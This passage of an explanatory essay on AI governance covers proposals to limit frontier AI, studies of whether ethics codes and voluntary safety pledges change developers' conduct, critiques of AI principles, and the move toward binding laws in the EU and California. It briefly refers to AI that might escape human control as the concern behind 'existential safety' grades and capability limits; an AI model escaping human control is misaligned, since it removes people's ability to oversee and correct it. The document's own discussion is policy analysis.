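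Amodei instead proposes legislation to slow development without stopping it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, and that he suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. That is at least four times the 14-day wait Anthropic has imposed on itself, presumably because a law would also hold back its competitors. Casar responded that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

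### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is closer to the two campaigns than anything the company had published before. According to NDTV Profit, Altman and Brockman want to limit how far even a perfectly aligned system exceeds people in capability, because people could still lose control of it. This is a considerable concession, since most developers' safety policies accept a capable model once it has adequate safeguards.

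The three texts still differ in where they start.

| | Red-lines call | Statement on Superintelligence | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would act | Governments, through a treaty | Unstated; in practice, governments | Frontier developers, by agreement |
| Starting position | Some uses and behaviours are forbidden | Nobody develops superintelligence | Development continues up to a limit |
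| What would loosen it | Nothing, if the lines are strict | Scientific consensus and public support | Better safety methods, greater human abilities and proof of safeguards |
| Who would check | A new international body | Unstated | Unstated |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None | None |

FLI's Statement would require people who want to build superintelligence to persuade scientists and the public first, while OpenAI's proposal would let developers continue until they reach a threshold they have agreed among themselves. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

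The proposal commits OpenAI to very little on its own. The company has decided to publish its perplexity scores, and outsiders can check whether it does. It also wants every frontier developer to match its pledge to forgo superintelligence rather than give up human control. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a system threatened that control, and nobody expects it to announce that one did and then build it anyway. The pledge would mean more if it included a trigger, such as a perplexity score at which OpenAI would stop until outside experts had approved its safeguards.

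OpenAI leaves the largest question, how much smarter than people AI should become, to society. In 2023 Altman and colleagues wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this. The new proposal doesn't include one, and neither does FLI's condition on public support. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot".

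One of those details is what counts as human ability. OpenAI would let the limits rise as people become more capable. If that includes what people can do with AI's help, each new model would raise the limit for the next. For example, the rule might allow AI to be 20% more capable than people who use AI, and each new model might close half of that gap. If people started at 100, the rule would permit a model at 120. That model would raise people to 110, and the rule would then permit a model at 132. After ten rounds the limit would be above 300, even if safety had not improved. OpenAI's separate requirement to prove safeguards at each threshold could interrupt this process, but the limit relative to people would not.

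Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He described OpenAI's post as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the idea, because a fixed limit measured against unaided people would be a real limit, but it is a fair description of the proposal until developers agree on a number. Pachocki is in an unusual position to press for that number. He signed the red-lines call in 2025, and *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he has proposed limits for the whole industry.

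## Studies of whether principles change what developers do

Individual companies' records show which promises they kept, but rarely why. To learn more, researchers have run an experiment, interviewed ethics staff and scored companies' published documents. Most of this work measures compliance, meaning whether conduct matches a commitment, whatever the cause. It provides much less evidence about effect, meaning how conduct differed from what it would have been without the commitment.

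### Compliance and effect

Suppose a company keeps 8 of the 10 commitments in a pledge but already practised 7 of those 8 before it signed. Its compliance is 80%, but the pledge added at most one practice, which the company may have planned anyway. A company with a much lower score could have changed far more.

| Company | Practised before signing | Practised a year later | Compliance | Most the pledge can have added |
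|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 1 |
| B | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 4 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 |

The table assumes that no company dropped a practice during the year. A pledge can also keep a company from dropping practices it already has. If company A would have abandoned two of its seven practices to keep up with rivals, the pledge may have preserved those two and added one, but an observer would see only the addition. Either way, measuring the pledge's effect requires an estimate of what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

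Comparing companies that signed with companies that didn't is an unreliable way to measure a pledge's effect, because companies choose whether to sign, and signing is easiest for those that already do most of what the pledge asks. For example, if signers follow 80% of the recommended practices and non-signers 50%, but the figures a year earlier were 78% and 49%, then the signers improved by two points and the others by one. The best estimate of the effect is therefore one point, not 30, and even that assumes both groups would have improved at the same rate without the pledge.

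There is some evidence of this kind of selection in AI. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which signed in stages. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The seven that signed in July averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of that gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

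Non-signers can also copy signers. If a pledge leads one company to publish its safety tests and a rival does the same to avoid looking careless, the pledge has changed both companies, but a comparison between them would show no effect.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

Random assignment removes the selection problem, because chance decides who receives the principles. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) used random assignment to test the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

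Each participant imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half the participants that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that the culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short cases about matters such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. For each case, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

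The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, for students or professionals. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not (38%).

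In another vignette, students had to say whether they would copy a company's data to a personal drive to work at home. None of the 29 students with the code said yes, and only one of the 34 without it did. A code can't add much where nearly everyone already behaves well, and a pledge likewise can't add a practice that a company already has.

NC State (2018), the researchers' university, quoted Emerson Murphy-Hill as saying that they "were unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions. The study could still have missed a moderate effect. If half of the control group would choose a given answer, the code would have to shift that share by about 27 percentage points for samples of 49 and 56 professionals to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. On one vignette about intellectual property, 36% of the professionals without the code chose the second option, compared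 with 18% of those with it. With 22 comparisons, a gap that large can easily arise by chance, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

The control group is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in principles generally. Those participants were also told that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. It can't show what would happen in a company that never mentioned ethics. It also measured what people said they would do in invented situations, where acting well required no sacrifice. The code it tested was for individuals, which is very different from a chief executive's promise about a whole company.

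Earlier studies in other fields were more favourable. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical choices when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect, one of them the 1998 study of business students on which they modelled their own. They also cite a 1996 study in which codes did little to stop information-systems staff from misusing computers. Codes may therefore work in some settings, but the six positive results concern simulated decisions, so they have the same weakness as McNamara and colleagues' negative result.

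One incidental result suggests that a memorable example of what went wrong may influence an engineer more than a list of duties does. When asked whether they recognised any of the cases, nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of those nineteen would have written the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to write it. The comparison wasn't randomised, so students who followed the news may have differed from the rest in other ways.

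### Whether staff can act on a principle

Unlike the lead developer in the experiment, people who work on AI ethics inside companies are often not free to choose. Ali and colleagues studied such staff in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found that companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Companies announced principles but put launching products and meeting performance targets first. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they had to persuade product teams one at a time, relying on charm and personal influence.

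This put the staff at risk. Someone who asks a team to delay a launch makes enemies, and without support from senior managers she faces them alone. Ali and colleagues found that the risk may be especially serious for people from marginalised backgrounds, whom AI ethics is supposed to help protect. They still thought individuals could start a change, but that completing it would require a shift in power inside the company.

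*It's about power*, a related 2023 paper on software engineers by Widder and colleagues, cited in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), suggests a similar diagnosis in its title. If lack of power is the obstacle, the experiment's null result is less surprising, because reading an ethics code doesn't help an engineer who already knows that a product is harmful but can't stop it.

Interviews of this kind are useful for explaining how a principle fails between the press release and the product, but they are a poor way to measure how often this happens. Frustrated staff may be more willing to talk, and ethics staff might have little to report about a principle that worked smoothly. Interviewers also can't observe the same company without its principles, where the staff might have had even less influence.

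Later audits at least suggest that the problem is common. One of the White House commitments was to empower the teams responsible for trust and safety. Wang and colleagues checked 16 companies for a public statement that they had such a team and had given it adequate resources or real authority, and found one only at Google and Inflection. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company.

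### The audit of the White House commitments

In the White House text, companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report on the models' limitations. The text didn't specify how to check whether they had kept these promises, so Wang and colleagues, who worked at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on its wording. They searched for documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with sufficient evidence.

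The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to show results.

The average slightly overstates the companies' performance. Four of the 30 indicators concern marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Eight of the 16 companies received all four points because they made no models that produce either and so had nothing to mark. Excluding those points from the calculation lowers the average to exactly 50%.

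Other points took nearly as little effort to earn. All 16 companies earned one for joining a forum that shares safety standards, because all belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. All 16 also earned a point for reporting what their models could do, which a company would want to advertise anyway, and Wang and colleagues say that market forces clearly encourage such reporting. This is probably the clearest example in the audit of compliance that hardly changed what companies did.

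Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The study's summary gives an average of 17%, while its detailed table gives 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the summary scores at zero and the table at 100%. Even the higher figure is poor, but it may reflect companies' secrecy more than their security. Explaining publicly how weights are guarded may help a thief, so a well-protected company could sensibly publish little and score zero, while a poorly protected one could score higher by publishing confident claims about its security.

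Some judgements were also close. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, then settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. Since companies earned about half of the points, two people scoring at random at that rate would agree about half of the time. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. "Protecting children", for example, could mean many things. Meta received that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

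Before this audit, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, had asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. She found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information. Her conclusions were similar to the audit's, although both relied on what companies chose to disclose.

Wang and colleagues recognise that none of this measures the effect of the commitments. They recommend that companies report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they changed because of it. This would help, but companies have an incentive to credit a pledge with improvements they had already planned, so the reports would also need to describe their earlier practices.

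### What followed the Seoul summit

The commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework with its risk thresholds and planned responses. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR counted 12 companies with published policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that the other eight signatories had not kept this promise, including all three from China. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that one of those three, Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai), still had no published framework.

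Twelve of the 20 companies (60%) complied with the Seoul commitment to publish a framework. But three of them had published theirs before the summit: Anthropic, in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The commitment can therefore have led at most nine companies to publish a first framework.

The commitment probably led some of those nine companies to publish. Several frameworks appeared in the weeks around the deadline, which was a summit in Paris in February 2025, and companies that had been planning to publish anyway would have had no reason to choose the same few weeks. The commitment may have affected only the date for some of them, and others may have been preparing for forthcoming European rules. Even so, this is better evidence of an effect than a high score would be, because it connects a particular action to a particular promise.

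The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met their commitment to publish a framework. A company could publish one on time and still fall short, for instance by leaving out what it would do if a model crossed a threshold.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Much of the problem was vague wording, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies attached to serious steps such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

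These low scores partly reflect the choice of standard, since AI companies have had a few years to develop such practices and airlines have had decades. But a company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would score 54%, three times the median. Companies that made the same promise at Seoul therefore produced documents of very different quality, and most could have promised much more by using what was already in their rivals' frameworks.

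A low score here does not show whether a company keeps its promises. Ranking companies only by compliance would favor those with the vaguest promises, because vague promises are hard to break.

### Two indexes over time

Repeated audits can do one thing that a single audit can't, which is to show change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored developers since 2023 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to energy use. Academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run it. Two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House audit, so the two projects share a method and probably some of the same blind spots. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores.)

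*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The researchers replaced the indicators in 2025 and added new companies, including some from China, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

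The rise in 2024 is more informative. In 2023, the researchers scored companies on existing public documents. In 2024, they kept the same 100 indicators but asked each company to submit a report. Every company they scored in both years disclosed something new, and companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Because the companies wrote the reports in response to this request, the index almost certainly caused some of the disclosures. This is one of the clearest effects in this literature, but it came from an outside team asking specific questions, not from a principle the companies had adopted.

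Disclosure didn't always last, either. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score in 2025 was among the best. Disclosure is also cheaper than most safety measures, and a company can reveal how much water its training used without using any less.

Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. As in the earlier comparison of signers with non-signers, the signers may have been more open to begin with. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a good one.

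The Future of Life Institute runs the other index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The grades follow the American school scale, where a C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0.

| Company | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | F |
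| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Existential safety means preparing for AI that might escape human control or threaten humanity's survival, risks that several Asilomar clauses address. The two companies on the list led by established Asilomar signatories, Google DeepMind and xAI, finished third and seventh. Two companies are too few to show whether signing mattered, but they do show that a company can get a poor grade even if its leader signed.

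In its summary, the institute describes its aim as "creating reputational pressure" on companies towards higher standards. Press coverage such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) helps to apply that pressure. But the grades don't yet suggest that it works. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four had received lower grades since the winter 2025 edition and only Meta had received a higher one. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. This doesn't prove that the index failed, because the companies might have retreated further without it, and reviewers may expect more as models become more capable.

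One reason for caution about the grades is that the institute campaigns on the same issues. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* also lists a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that the institute launched in early 2026. The seven reviewers volunteered, and the institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but one runs an advocacy group and another initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. A company could therefore fairly object to some of the standards, though none of this makes the grades wrong.

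Other indicators record whether a company signed the EU code or took part in a G7 reporting scheme. Using the index to test whether signing improves conduct would therefore be partly circular, because the index already counts signing as good conduct. The index's section on safety frameworks also relies on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so its low grades don't independently confirm SaferAI's low scores.

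The hardest problem, which the institute acknowledges, is that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, and outsiders can't inspect most of the practices that matter. An index won't reflect a dangerous failure that a company reports to its regulator but not to the public, and a company may score well for describing an impressive safety test even if it then ignores the result.

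### What each design can establish

The study designs differ most in how well they can show that a principle changed what developers do. The table ranks them on that basis, strongest first.

| Design | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real commitments assigned at random | None of the studies above | Effect on conduct | Whether the result holds for other companies |
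| Principles assigned at random in invented cases | McNamara and colleagues | Effect on stated intentions | What people do at work |
| Dated change after a pledge or request | Seoul frameworks; the 2024 transparency reports | That something changed, and when | Other causes at the same time |
| Interviews | *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* | How a principle gets lost or followed inside a company | How common this is |
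| Audit of conduct at one date | Wang and colleagues | Compliance, as far as companies disclose it | What they did before |
| Scoring of written promises | Stelling and colleagues | How much companies have promised | Whether they do it |

A higher-ranked study isn't more useful for every purpose. The vignette experiment ranks second because it randomly assigned who saw the code, but it is also the furthest removed from a frontier developer's decisions. Someone writing a new pledge would probably learn more from the interviews, which at least show where the last pledge failed.

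### A study that could measure effect

There are too few frontier developers for a study that randomly assigns companies to sign a pledge now or a year later. With six companies in each group, and changes that typically varied by 1.5 practices from one company to another, the study would reliably detect an effect only if the pledge added about 2.4 practices out of 10. Companies would also watch and copy one another during the year.

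A better plan would be to randomise the commitments. Twelve companies could each agree to a list of 10 practices, such as reporting serious incidents within 30 days or letting an outside laboratory test a model before release. A separate lottery for each company would then choose five that it had to commit to publicly at once, and the other five would become commitments a year later. Every company would have both immediate and delayed commitments, so a generally careful company couldn't distort the comparison, and no company could choose only the promises it already planned to keep.

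Auditors with access to internal records would measure all 10 practices before the lottery and again a year later, preferably without knowing which five had been chosen. Suppose companies followed 60% of both sets at the start, and a year later followed 80% of the chosen practices and 72% of the rest. A typical audit would report only the 80% compliance, but the pledge's estimated effect would be eight percentage points, the difference between the two sets.

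Twelve companies would provide 120 combinations of company and practice. If these were independent, the study would have a four in five chance of detecting an effect of about 26 points, but it would probably miss an effect of eight points. Measuring each practice at the start would make the estimate somewhat more precise, and adding smaller developers would help more. A company might also neglect the five practices it hadn't yet promised, which would make the pledge look more effective than it was. Auditors could check whether those practices got worse.

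The main obstacle is that companies would have to let chance decide which safety promises they made first, and some would refuse. A year's delay would also be hard to defend for an urgent precaution, so the list should contain only practices that can wait. A weaker version, without a lottery, would have the outside auditors due under the White House accord record what each company already did before it adopted the minimum standards. This would provide the baseline measurement that nearly all of these studies lack.

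## Why voluntary principles lack force and how some gain it

By 2019 so many organisations had published principles for AI that researchers began to survey them. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, including the Asilomar Principles, OpenAI's Charter, Google's principles, the Montreal Declaration and the Partnership on AI's tenets, and sorted their contents under 11 headings. No heading appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

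*Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 paper by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, found something similar in 36 documents. It grouped 47 principles under eight themes, such as professional responsibility and human control of technology, and noted that the documents interpreted them differently.

### Why shared headings need not mean agreement

The totals show less agreement than they seem to. The five most common headings appear a combined 308 times across the 84 documents, out of a possible 420. The 112 omissions are enough for every document to lack at least one of the five, so the totals don't prove that any document contains them all, though many probably do.

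Documents can also ask for different things under the same heading. On transparency, some called for developers to disclose their source code, while others called for them to disclose that they were using AI at all. Data-protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues found that when documents said who should benefit from AI, companies tended to mention their customers, while other documents named humanity, "all sentient creatures" or the planet. A company that improves a product for people who can afford it has met the standard of benefiting customers, but perhaps none of the others.

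Two of the Asilomar commitments barely show up in this kind of count. Jobin and colleagues put "non-subversion" under avoiding harm, together with safety and security, so a document that calls only for software to be hard to hack counts the same as one that calls for AI's owners to respect elections. Shared prosperity is spread across the headings of justice, benefit and solidarity. Solidarity, which has the most direct calls to redistribute AI's gains, appears in only six documents.

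The lists weren't independent of one another either. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) asked whether the lists overlapped because of a deep consensus or just because groups read the same papers and built on each other's work. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The Asilomar organisers started from other people's lists, and Blue and Hogan write that the Asilomar Principles then set the agenda for later ones.

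### Principles that conflict

Whittlestone and colleagues start from the premise that a principle is useful in practice only if it helps someone decide a case. Principles broad enough for nearly everyone to accept, such as using AI for "the benefit of humanity", rule out very little. More demanding principles conflict with one another, and people disagree about what words such as "fairness" mean. A list of principles therefore can't settle a hard case by itself, and agreeing on a list may only postpone the disagreement.

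The main example comes from a committee of the British House of Lords, which wrote that it was unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. Suppose doctors detect a disease in 850 of every 1,000 patients who have it, and a system that can't explain itself detects 900. Following the committee's rule would mean 50 more missed diagnoses. Some patients might accept that in return for an explanation, but the rule doesn't mention the trade-off.

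Canca (2020) draws a distinction that helps with some of these conflicts. She treats respect for autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm, and justice as core principles, and transparency, privacy and consent as instrumental ones, which matter because they protect something else. In the medical example, the explanation matters mainly because it lets patients make their own decisions. If a hospital can protect that choice in another way, for instance by telling patients how often the system is wrong and letting them refuse it, it may not need the explanation. But the distinction doesn't help when two core principles conflict, as when a system makes care better on average and worse for a minority.

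Whittlestone and colleagues still support having principles, which they think can give values more weight inside institutions and provide a basis for standards and law. They recommend studying the conflicts between principles case by case. Some are unavoidable trade-offs, which they think the public should help decide, and others exist only because of current technology, so research might remove them.

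Industry promises not to build autonomous weapons have been cited as an example of a principle specific enough to guide action, though one that applies to a single sector and has many opponents. Google withdrew its own weapons pledge in 2025, which suggests that even a specific principle may not last.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Medicine is the usual example of a field where general principles work. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that they work there because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. The table shows his comparison and the main changes since then.

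| What medicine has | AI development in 2019 | Changes by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common aim, and a duty to put the patient first | Companies' main duty is to shareholders | OpenAI's directors must put its mission first on safety issues |
| A long professional history with detailed norms | Developers come from many fields, with no shared idea of a good developer | Little, apart from the habit of publishing safety frameworks |
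| Proven ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and precedents | Methods tried mostly in universities | Companies test models against written thresholds, of very uneven quality |
| Licences, malpractice law and professional penalties | A professional body can expel a member, who can go on working | Fines for companies under some laws, but no licence to practise |

Hospitals and drug companies also need money, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps them from putting profit ahead of patients' interests, and that no comparable framework covered AI.

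Medical history supports him on this. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 set out principles for research on human beings after the Nazi experiments. Yet the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, continued for another 25 years, until 1972. The United States passed its National Research Act two years later.

The same history suggests that AI's weakness may be temporary, because medicine acquired its institutions over time, often after scandals. Mittelstadt thought AI was unlikely to follow soon, though he proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems. His argument shows that principles need institutions behind them, not that they are worthless. He cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having a code of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that a code could have an effect if an organisation enforced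 it and made it part of its culture.

Elizabeth Seger (2022) replied to this kind of criticism in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance*. She accepts that high-level principles make a poor starting point for detailed design rules, but she thinks their main value is their influence on the culture of the people who build AI. This is plausible, given how well the Asilomar guests received a talk on breaking the taboo on AI safety. But it is very hard to test, and a company could claim such influence when nobody outside could see it.

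### Framing, uselessness and delay

Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, object more to the questions these statements leave out than to their vagueness. They examined several prominent statements, including the Partnership's tenets and the Montreal Declaration, and argue that these treat the arrival of AI as inevitable and ethics as a matter of good design, overseen by experts. On those assumptions, the only question left is how to build a system, and people who would rather not have it at all have nothing to contribute.

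This describes the Asilomar Principles fairly well, but it isn't true of every statement. The Toronto Declaration began from existing human-rights law, and the 2025 calls for prohibitions concern whether people should build some systems at all.

In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Luke Munn (2022) calls AI ethics principles meaningless because people dispute their terms, isolated because the industry and its professional training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. He adds that they take money and attention away from work that might do more good, such as auditing AI systems.

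Munn's first three points are mostly right about the documents of 2016 to 2019. The last is harder to accept, because auditors need a standard, and companies' own promises can provide one, as the White House commitments did.

A more serious charge is that companies publish principles to delay regulation. Mittelstadt reports this view and finds it "difficult to dismiss", because a company's promise to regulate itself gives politicians a reason not to act. Blue and Hogan cite several other critics who hold this view. Jobin and colleagues found that companies were especially keen to build public trust in AI through their documents, while fewer documents included warnings that trust could reduce scrutiny.

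A critic who claims that voluntary principles delay regulation would have to show that legislators would have acted sooner without them. Companies' motives don't settle this, because a pledge might delay a law by years or not at all, whether or not it was sincere. Whittlestone and colleagues think principles can prepare the ground for regulation, which implies that they could speed it up. California is a small test case because its legislators considered the Asilomar Principles and binding AI bills in the same session.

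### California's two resolutions

California's first resolution on the Asilomar Principles, ACR 215, had 73 sponsors, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). It passed in the summer of 2018 with support from both parties. LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) records that the secretary of state added it to the year's official acts on 7 September.

The second resolution, ACR 96, was nearly identical, but it failed. According to the California Legislature's record, the Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August 2023, and nine days later the Senate sent it to the judiciary committee, where it went no further. On the day of that referral, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), the state filed another AI resolution that had passed both houses. It supported the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and committed the legislature to examining and implementing the blueprint's principles.

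Even the Future of Life Institute, which called the 2018 endorsement historic, acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". ACR 96 gave a task only to the Assembly's chief clerk, who was to send copies to the resolution's author. Nobody registered support or opposition, which suggests that neither the institute nor the AI companies thought much depended on the resolution.

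*23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of ACR 96, lists four AI bills from the same session that would have created legal duties or new public bodies. By July, appropriations committees had shelved two, and a third bill's author had postponed it for a year. The fourth, which called for an inventory of the state's high-risk automated systems, was waiting for a hearing.

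Legislators unanimously approved the general principles in ACR 96 while specific bills stalled, which shows that endorsing a principle is much easier than legislating on it. This seems to support the charge of delay, but the endorsement may not have made legislators less willing to pass the bills. The shelved bills had been before committees that review public spending, whereas ACR 96 cost the state nothing.

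### Adoption by states

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and 42 countries signed up to them. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The first includes reducing economic inequality, which makes it the nearest equivalent to Asilomar's clause on shared prosperity.

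The OECD text addresses both governments and the organisations that build and use AI, so it is clearer than the Asilomar list about who is responsible. Governments also report to one another on their progress. But an OECD recommendation isn't legally binding, so a country that let AI widen inequality would at worst face embarrassing questions.

The OECD's work has influenced law most clearly through its definition of an AI system. The European Union's AI Act follows the definition closely, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses similar wording. Legislators can easily borrow a definition because they need one anyway and adopting it doesn't commit them to anything.

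### Statutes

Clause 21 of the Asilomar Principles says that developers must plan for catastrophic risks and reduce them, with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". It doesn't specify which developers it covers or set a penalty, but two later laws do both.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines for breaches can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How much risk a provider may leave in place is still open to interpretation, but a regulator can now dispute the provider's interpretation.

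California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies most strictly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The company decides most of the framework's content, but ignoring the framework breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

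| What the law adds | EU AI Act | California's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Providers of general-purpose models | Large frontier developers |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10^25 calculations | 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue |
| Who sets the safety standard | The law, with a code of practice as guidance | Mostly the company |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

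For a company with annual revenue of 20 billion euros or dollars, the maximum European fine of 600 million euros would equal about 11 days' revenue, and one Californian penalty about 26 minutes' revenue. A court could impose several penalties, and a finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would damage its reputation. Still, the money alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

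California's approach also gives companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely. A company that promises to stop training at a precise threshold can break the law by continuing, while one that uses the hedged wording SaferAI criticised can hardly violate it. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped a change like the one Anthropic made when it replaced its pause commitment, though it does bar companies from making such changes in secret.

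New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety rules. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

California's law requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an independent audit. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors but has no penalty. If a company were covered by both, its auditor would have no power to punish it, and California's attorney general may never see the audit.

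### What happened to shared prosperity and non-subversion

As the Asilomar commitments moved towards binding law, legislators kept the ones about safety and dropped or narrowed most of the others.

| Asilomar commitment | California resolution, 2018 | OECD principles | EU AI Act | California's 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing catastrophic risk | Endorsed | General duty of safety, not binding | Binding | Binding |
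| Control of self-improving AI | Endorsed | Not specific | Partly, through systemic risk | Partly, through loss of control |
| Shared prosperity | Endorsed | Inclusive growth, not binding | No duty to share gains | No duty to share gains |
| Non-subversion | Endorsed | Democratic values, not binding | In part | No general duty |

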